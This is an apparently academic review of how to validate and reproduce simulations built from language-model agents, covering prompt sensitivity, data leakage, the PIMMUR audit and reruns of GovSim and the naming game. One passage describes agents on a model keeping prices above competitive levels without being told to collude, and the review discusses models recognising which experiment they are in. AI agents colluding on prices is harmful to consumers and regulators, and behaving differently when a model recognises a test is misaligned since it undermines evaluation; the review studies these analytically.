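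Even in a pilot study, a simulation has to outperform simpler methods. In REFLEX, GLM-5.3 predicted the direction of human effects far better when asked directly than by simulation. The model may have memorized some of the published results, which would not help it with a new question. Still, anyone planning a simulated pilot could first ask the model for its prediction, then see what the simulation adds.

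*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, by Wu, Peng and colleagues, sets a stricter limit. They argue that agents vary too little because training rewards the most common responses. Their example is a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's guesses peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's did, but it chose the numbers in between much less often. A researcher could use this simulation to learn where the peaks lie, but not what share of people choose other numbers. When agents vary too little, Wu and colleagues would restrict claims to qualitative patterns in the group. If the average is also wrong, even those claims are in doubt. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, 18 kept to qualitative claims about the group, but only nine had checked how much the agents varied.

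Even within this limit, qualitative claims can fail. The direction of an effect is a qualitative pattern, and GLM-5.3's simulations matched the human direction in only about two-thirds of the REFLEX experiments. A lack of variety among agents can also determine whether a group splits into camps at all. Wu and colleagues accept this last point and ask for more validation when a phenomenon depends on differences between agents.

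Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the published version of their review, consider validation a bigger issue than stability. They class stability tests as verification, which shows that a model behaves consistently, whereas validation shows that it represents the world. Validation also has to fit the study's purpose. A study of feed algorithms should compare what agents share and whom they connect with against real data, and gains little from checking whether their posts sound human. Of the 35 studies they reviewed, 22 relied mainly on subjective judgements, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable, and 15 used nothing else.

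According to Larooij and Törnberg, classical models have earned trust either by matching data closely or, like Schelling's, by being simple enough for a reader to see why the result occurs. Societies of language-model agents are hard to fit to data and hard to understand, so at present they offer neither advantage. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that these societies may be most useful for early theorising.

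However, some of these societies are easier to understand than others. The table and equation that Flint and colleagues used for the naming game are almost as clear as Schelling's counters. This method works because agents in the game have only two moves and a short memory, so it offers little help with a simulated town.

Ye and colleagues hold that a claim should be no stronger than its audit supports. If cooperation depends on the persona's layout, a researcher who wants to compare the simulation with people doesn't know which layout to use. They therefore want to know whether a finding is stable before anyone tries to validate it. They answer the objection that every empirical method is sensitive to something by saying that other fields have developed protocols for dealing with sensitivity, and this one has not.

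An unstable simulation may still be valid in one of its versions, since researchers might be able to use human data to choose the layout. They would then have to test the chosen version on new data, as Cummins's small study showed.

The other common objection to audits is cost, but partial audits at least seem affordable. Of the 21 studies that Wu and colleagues examined, 20 included some sensitivity analysis. The share is probably lower across the field, because Wu and colleagues chose highly cited papers and papers from leading conferences. Larooij and Törnberg found that most studies in their review relied on a single run.

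### Stable and wrong about people

A simulation can pass every robustness test and still be wrong. Let $T$ be the true value for people, $b$ an error that occurs under every prompt, and $d_p$ the further deviation caused by prompt $p$. The simulated outcome is then:

$$Y_p = T + b + d_p$$

Comparing prompts shows how much $d_p$ varies but doesn't measure $b$. If people cooperate 40 per cent of the time and four prompts give 78, 79, 80 and 81 per cent, the result is very stable but about 40 points too high. Testing more models can reveal only the part of $b$ that differs between them, and models trained on similar texts probably have much of $b$ in common.

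Researchers can detect such errors only with human data, and the errors don't always go in the same direction. Larooij and Törnberg cite a simulation of Reddit in which early likes and dislikes influenced agents more than they influence people, the opposite of what happened with comment scores in REFLEX. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), language models simulating susceptibility to misinformation gave too much weight to people's attitudes and too little to their social networks. Rewording the prompt could easily leave an error like this in place.

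Some results may even be stable because agents are reproducing a published finding from memory, not generating it through a social process. Larooij and Törnberg call this data leakage. A famous experiment remains recognisable in most paraphrases, so a remembered answer could survive all of them. A better test is to change the rules so that theory predicts a different result. The agents' behaviour should then change if they are responding to the situation rather than repeating the published finding.

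### When the agents are the subject

If a researcher is studying AI agents rather than people, the results don't need to match human data, and even the prompt's layout matters because it is part of how agents are used in practice. The 75-point fall in cooperation is then a finding about GPT-5.2. Two operators who believe they have given their agents the same instructions may get very different societies.

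A harmful result under one prompt can show that the harm is possible. For example, one well-checked configuration is enough to show that agents on a given model can keep prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to collude, and lower prices under another prompt don't refute that. The sensitivity is itself worrying for a regulator, because an inspector reading a firm's instructions could easily overlook the phrases that raise prices.

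Three things can still undermine such a finding. Parsing errors in the software may have produced the behaviour. The prompt may have included instructions to behave that way, as some role descriptions in Emergence World did. Or the prompt may be unlike anything an operator would write, so that the finding is true but has little bearing on deployed systems. The finding also doesn't establish how often the harm would occur. Measuring that requires repeated runs with a realistic range of prompts.

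A reassuring result needs much broader evidence, because it is a claim about all the prompts that operators might use. Suppose 5 per cent of those prompts would make a society collapse every time. A test of one randomly chosen prompt would miss the problem 95 per cent of the time, and a researcher would need to test 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If a researcher tries 30 and sees no collapse, the true share of dangerous prompts could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. These figures hold only if the prompts are a random sample of those in use, and a researcher's own paraphrases are unlikely to be one.

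The same asymmetry applies to models. A single model that behaves badly disproves the claim that agents never do, but good behavior in one model is weak evidence about other models, including its own successor. Wu and colleagues cite work by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2 was more cooperative than people in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Llama 3 was markedly more exploitative. An operator who upgraded to Llama 3 and still relied on the Llama 2 result would have been using a test of a different agent.

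## Reproducing results across papers

When a second team repeats a published simulation and gets a different result, what the difference means depends on what the team kept the same. The team may have run the original code on the original model version, written a new program from the paper's description, or deliberately switched to another model or prompt.

| Test | What stays the same | What a failure can mean |
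|---|---|---|
| Rerun | code, prompts and model version | the original result was luck, the model or software has changed, or the published code differs from the code the team used |
| Rebuild | the description and the model version | the paper leaves out something that matters, or one of the two programs has a bug |
| Variation | the question and the measured outcome | the result does not extend to the new model or prompt |

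A successful rerun of the original code shows that it produces the published numbers, but the rerun would also repeat any bug in the code. Getting the same result from an independently rebuilt simulation makes a bug less likely, because two teams rarely make the same mistake independently. If the result does not appear under a different configuration, it still holds for the original one, but the claim becomes narrower.

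A failed replication is hard to interpret when it changes both the code and the model. Downes and colleagues rebuilt the naming game and also switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The groups still agreed on a letter, but M won only 7 of the 20 baseline runs, whereas it had won most runs on every model in the original study. The new model, the new code or the settings may explain the difference. The original study used a temperature of 0.5 and cut answers off after six tokens, which leaves room for little more than the chosen letter. The rebuild used a temperature of 0.7. The original values appear only in the supplementary material, and Downes and colleagues cite their own departure from them as an example of how easily readers miss such details.

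### How often papers make this possible

Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations, checking whether a programmer could find each detail in the paper and its linked files or would have to guess it. They gave only partial credit for a statement that agents "have a memory module", because it leaves out what enters the memory and how the memory appears in the prompt. No paper fully specified its main call to the model, and in 77 per cent of cases a programmer would have had to guess how the program builds prompts and parses answers.

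The naming-game study is better documented than most, with published code and prompts, yet Downes and colleagues found 21 points at which two programmers might choose differently. They varied six of these. The supplementary material specifies four, and the main text specifies a fifth, which is easy to overlook. The sixth, how to handle an unreadable answer, was left open, but it made no difference because fewer than 1 per cent of answers were unreadable.

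Rerunning a study is of limited use if the original paper reports only one run, because readers can't tell how much the results should vary between runs. Larooij and Törnberg found that most of the 35 studies they reviewed had this problem. Four of the 35 tested their model's internal consistency, for example by trying other prompts or revealing the names of the countries that agents represented, which the standard version hid. Larooij and Törnberg judged that none of the 35 did the sensitivity analysis needed to assess reliability. Wu and colleagues found some sensitivity analysis in nearly all the papers they reviewed, but they used a much less strict standard.

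### Six principles and 576 simulations

The largest review is *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026), whose latest version covers 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR stands for six principles for simulations used to make claims about people.

| Principle | Requirement | Simulations that met it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | agents differ in background, personality, values or role | 85.4 |
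| Interaction | agents react to each other, not to statistics the researcher wrote | 92.6 |
| Memory | agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5 |
| Minimal control | the prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7 |
| Unawareness | models cannot tell what the experiment is about | 37.7 |
| Realism | the researchers compare results with human data, not only with theory | 36.1 |

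Of the 576 simulations, 91.1 per cent broke at least one principle and 14 met all six. About three dozen others could not be judged because information was missing. Some links to code led to empty repositories, and some papers printed only part of their prompts. Zhou and colleagues regard the percentages in the table as upper bounds because such gaps are excluded.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether six recent models could identify the purpose of each experiment from the simulation's instructions. The models were right in 65.2 per cent of cases, compared with 50.8 per cent for older models in a pilot study of 39 papers. The researchers conclude that more capable models are less suitable for repeating known experiments. However, part of the increase may come from the different selection of papers, and a model that can identify an experiment when asked does not necessarily think about its purpose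 while taking part in it.

The minimal-control figure depends heavily on which model does the judging, just as the simulations' outcomes depend on which model runs them. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28.0 per cent of the simulations and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73.1 per cent. Zhou and colleagues counted a violation when at least three of six models flagged one. On 33 simulations that people also judged, agreement between each model and the human verdict averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models often flagged personality traits that the human judges considered a normal part of a persona.

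A simulation that breaks a principle can still be reproducible, and its result can still be true. Zhou and colleagues also don't apply the principles to studies of AI agents for their own sake.

### Five results under changed conditions

Zhou and colleagues then ran five published experiments in their original form and in a form that follows the principles.

| Experiment | Main change | Original form | Changed form |
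|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | no instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% of agents believe the story at the end | 32.8% believe it |
| Social balance | agents infer who likes whom from conversation | 60.7% of groups end up balanced | 34.4% end up balanced |
| Telephone game | no instruction to pass the message on accurately | the meaning decays slowly | the meaning decays faster |
| Herd effect | agents hear their peers' views in a discussion instead of reading a count | agents often switch to the peers' answer | agents switch less often |
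| Network growth | agents choose friends after talking, without seeing how many friends each has | a few agents collect a great many friends | the same pattern appears |

These are variations on the original experiments, so a weaker effect doesn't mean the original numbers were wrong. The researchers also chose experiments that broke a principle and had complete code, so these five experiments can't be used to estimate how often published results would weaken.

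The fake-news experiment is the clearest case. The original prompt told agents to favour information that fits their beliefs, and the paper reported confirmation bias as a product of the simulated society. Removing that instruction lowered belief in the story by 23 points. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts, removing it still lowered belief by 16 points, so the effect does not depend on one wording. About a third of the agents believed the story even without the instruction, so false news still spread, but less than before.

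The social-balance result is harder to interpret. According to balance theory, groups of three tend towards patterns such as the enemy of an enemy being a friend. The original prompt told each agent about all the relationships in its group. Zhou and colleagues think agents recognised the theory and acted it out, and some agents did mention it in their reasoning. But agents can't balance relationships they don't know about, so hiding the relationships would weaken the effect even in agents that had never heard of the theory. The measurement also changed, because the original asked for a positive or negative label and the new version used software to score the tone of a written description.

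In the telephone game, Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between agents without an accuracy instruction and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079). They take this as a sign that the accuracy reported earlier came from the instruction. But the estimated difference between those two groups was larger than the one between the new and original versions, and much less precise, so the data don't show that the two groups behave alike.

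The network growth result held in the new form, although the evidence is rough. The exponent, which describes how quickly agents become rarer as popularity increases, was 1.90 in the original form and 2.13 in the new one, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference of −0.37 to 0.84. The researchers could run only 300 agents instead of the original 2,500 because each newcomer now talks to everyone already there, which takes about 45,000 conversations for 300 agents and would take over 3 million for 2,500.

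### Fish and rubbish

An outside rerun of the simulation GovSim followed the original more closely. In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), five agents share a resource such as a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, and then they talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, so the agents can safely take 10 tons each from a full lake. If the stock drops below 5 tons, fishing ends. Piatti and colleagues found that only the most powerful models kept the resource from collapsing. Adding a line that asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone overfished made the resource last four months longer.

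In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the fishing version with three runs per condition. They first had to replace outdated software and repair broken set-up files, which the original team later fixed as well. They left out the Claude models because of the cost of the commercial service.

All eight models had the same outcome in the reruns as before. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived all 12 months, while the other six collapsed within two months. The extra line lengthened survival by an average of 4.6 months across the eight models, close to the original average of four months, which covered more models. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 per cent, so the agreement across eight models is stronger evidence than the result for any one of them.

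The extra line's effect is better established than the explanation for it. The line appeals to a moral principle, but it also includes the amount that the agents can take without shrinking the stock. A model that fails because it can't work out this number would improve even if the principle had no effect on it. Giving some agents only the number would separate its effect from that of the principle.

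Curvo and colleagues then tested an inverted version of the game, in which agents share a house where rubbish piles up and each has to spend effort removing it. They describe the two games as mathematically equivalent. Eight of the models that failed the fishing game also played this version, and five of them survived in every run. The claim that only the largest models can cooperate therefore held up in the rerun of the fishing game but not in this variation.

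Curvo and colleagues suggest that the difference between the fishing and cleaning scenarios comes from loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also noticed that agents discussed a cleaning rota, probably because people write about household chores that way, while the fishers never discussed a rota. A simpler explanation may be that a model that tends to name large numbers will empty a lake but keep a house clean. GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each in the first month, which emptied the lake.

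When the fishing game was translated into Japanese, whether the English result held depended on the outcome measured. DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months in both languages, and Curvo and colleagues report no significant difference in behaviour. However, its total catch per agent fell from 119.4 tons in English to 85.8 in Japanese, out of a possible 120.

### A dispute over the naming game

Researchers can also agree on results but disagree about what caused them. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections to the naming-game study by Flint Ashery and colleagues. First, the program narrows an agent's list of names to the last one that matched, which makes further matches more likely. Second, the models may have learned from their training data how such games end, in which case the agents are repeating published research.

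Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, without rerunning the game. They asked what the set-up resembled, what a player should do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge on one option.

The original team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They defend the narrowing rule as a standard part of the naming game, and argue that it can't explain why groups favour one letter, because it works within pairs and treats all names alike. They also asked several models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was "one player". Answers drawn from the research literature should have been "a population", because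 nearly all papers on the naming game describe one. If every pair stuck to its first success, as the models recommended, different pairs would keep different names and the group would never agree.

They also cite results that knowledge of the game does not predict. Small committed minorities overturned established names, and groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one letter without any pressure, whereas a player that knows the textbook answer should keep a convention that works.

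Agreement on a name is weak evidence for either side, because an agent can repeat what worked and try something else after a failure without knowing the literature. The favoured letter is harder to explain by leakage, since published studies give no reason for M to beat Q, or for the strength of the bias to differ between models. But in their rebuild, Downes and colleagues detected no bias on Claude Sonnet 4.6, except when the prompt addressed the model as the player. So far, agreement has been reproduced on a newer model more consistently than the bias has.

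Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a risk and that it is hard to prove that a prompt overrides what a model learned in training. Changing the rules, for example by rewarding agents for choosing *different* letters, would be a useful test here too. Zhou and colleagues suggest using models trained only on historical texts, which contain nothing about later experiments. Such models could help with a game about letters, but they would be poor stand-ins for users of a social network.

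### What stands in the way

A simulation can't be rerun once the provider withdraws the model it used. This has happened to the 2023 epidemic simulation by Williams and colleagues, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. A team could rebuild it on a newer model, but couldn't tell whether a different result came from the model or from a gap in the paper's description of the simulation. If the original prompts and answers were saved, other researchers can still use them to check the parsing and the statistics, and can give the same prompts to a new model to see which decisions change.

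The same product name can refer to different model versions over time, and even a dated version may change, as the cases of apparent drift described earlier suggest. Chat applications also put the company's own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. The company may not publish these instructions and can change them at any time, so a simulation run through a chat application may include text the researchers have never seen. The interface for software developers usually lets researchers write the system prompt themselves.

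Researchers may also not report how they handled unreadable answers. The rule hardly matters when 1 per cent of answers fail and a random choice replaces them, but it matters much more when the program records each failure as a defection that the other agents can see and punish. Downes and colleagues therefore want researchers to report what the other agents see after a failure. They also ask for the exact version of any outside software that assembles prompts, since an update can change a default template even if the researcher changes nothing.

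Live data, such as the news feeds and internet searches in Emergence World, make an exact rerun impossible unless somebody has stored them. Even with a full archive, an agent that searched for something new during the rerun would get results from the time of the rerun instead of the original run.

### Open weights or stronger closed models

When a company publishes a model's weights, researchers can keep a copy, confirm with a checksum that it is unchanged, and run it for as long as they have suitable hardware. They can also read the probabilities behind each choice, which were needed to make the lookup tables for the naming game.

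Researchers may lack the hardware to run a model even when its weights are open. Curvo and colleagues needed one specialised graphics processor for the smaller open models and two for Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, was too large for them to run, so they paid for access to it, as they did for GPT-4o.

Closed models are the right choice when the question is about those models, or about the agents that companies deploy. The case for using them to simulate people is weaker. The best closed models are more capable than the best open ones, but recognition rose from the pilot to the full PIMMUR audit, which suggests that more capable models may recognize a classic experiment more easily. A team that wants a closed model for its main results could repeat the central comparison on an open one and archive that checkpoint. If the results agree, later researchers can rerun the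 open version after the closed model is gone. If they disagree, the team has learned that its claim doesn't hold for every model.

### What to report

The Audit Card of Ye and colleagues concerns how strong a claim should be. Other teams also need the materials to test it.

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Full prompts, with at least one filled-in example from late in a run | a template doesn't show how memories and history appear in the text, or what the program drops when the prompt gets too long |
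| Dated model identifier and dates of access, for every model used | a product name can change its meaning, and a separate model may have classified the results |
| Temperature, token limits, reasoning settings and numerical precision | each can change which action an agent takes |
| Parser rules, retries, fallback action and failure rate | unreadable answers can look like selfish or random behaviour |
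| Seeds, and the order in which agents act | another team can then recreate the same network and pairings, even if the model's own draws differ |
| The outcome of every run | an average can hide two different endings, and a rerun needs a range to compare with |
| Prompts tried and dropped | if a team tries ten prompts and none has a real effect, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one looks significant at the 5 per cent level |
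| Code, software versions and stored copies of outside data | the same program can behave differently after an update or with another day's news |

The failure rate is easy to report, and readers can see from it at once whether the rest of the parser row matters. Prompts that were tried and dropped are the hardest item for outsiders to check, so a team gains the most credibility by keeping a dated log of them from the start.

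Much of this can go into a configuration file that the program reads. Downes and colleagues designed part of their reporting standard so that such a file serves as the documentation, which prevents the paper from describing one prompt while the code uses another. Sarangi and colleagues divide the file into environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation metrics, so another team can replace one part without changing the others.

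### Two opposite findings, both correct

Suppose two papers test the effect of gossip, meaning that agents learn how their next partner has treated others. Paper A reports that gossip raises cooperation by 20 points, and Paper B reports that it lowers cooperation by 15. Paper A used model X with a persona written in prose, and Paper B used model Y with a persona written as bullet points.

Two papers that report opposite effects of gossip can both be right. Agents that want to cooperate can use gossip to avoid defectors, while agents that want to exploit others can use it to find cooperators. If the model or the persona's layout determines which kind of agent a society contains, changing either one can reverse the effect of gossip.

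To find out which of the two is responsible, the teams could jointly run all four combinations of model and persona, each with and without gossip. These are two of the results they might get, in percentage points:

| Configuration | Effect of gossip if the persona matters | Effect of gossip if the model matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model X, prose (Paper A) | +20 | +20 |
| Model X, bullets | −13 | +18 |
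| Model Y, prose | +17 | −12 |
| Model Y, bullets (Paper B) | −15 | −15 |

With 30 runs per condition, the joint study takes 240 runs. If runs have a standard deviation of 20 points, each effect has a 95 per cent interval of about plus or minus 10 points, which is narrow enough to tell these patterns apart. The top and bottom rows also serve as reruns. If model X with prose no longer gives an effect near +20, Paper A's own result has failed to reproduce, and there may be no disagreement left to explain.

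Real papers differ in more than two choices. If they differ in six, the teams can start from Paper A's configuration and change one choice at a time until they reach Paper B's, which takes seven configurations in all. The effect must change sign at some step. Because choices interact, that step may depend on the order of the changes, so the teams should repeat the process in a different order before attributing the reversal to any one choice.

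They should also write several versions of each prompt. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested five behavioural rules in a game about contributing to a common fund. The 268 configurations covered four models and many wordings, and each run with a rule had a matching run without it. Liu, Shang and colleagues then drew smaller samples from these configurations to see how many were needed for stable conclusions. Eight were enough to identify the leading rule every time, but even with 40, the conclusions about whether each rule had an effect matched those from the full set only 80 per cent of the time.

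One of the rules was that agents dislike inequality, and different wordings of it moved contributions in opposite directions. Two teams could therefore publish opposite findings about inequality even if they used the same model, game and persona. If Papers A and B each used their own sentence to describe gossip, the joint study would have to swap those sentences too.
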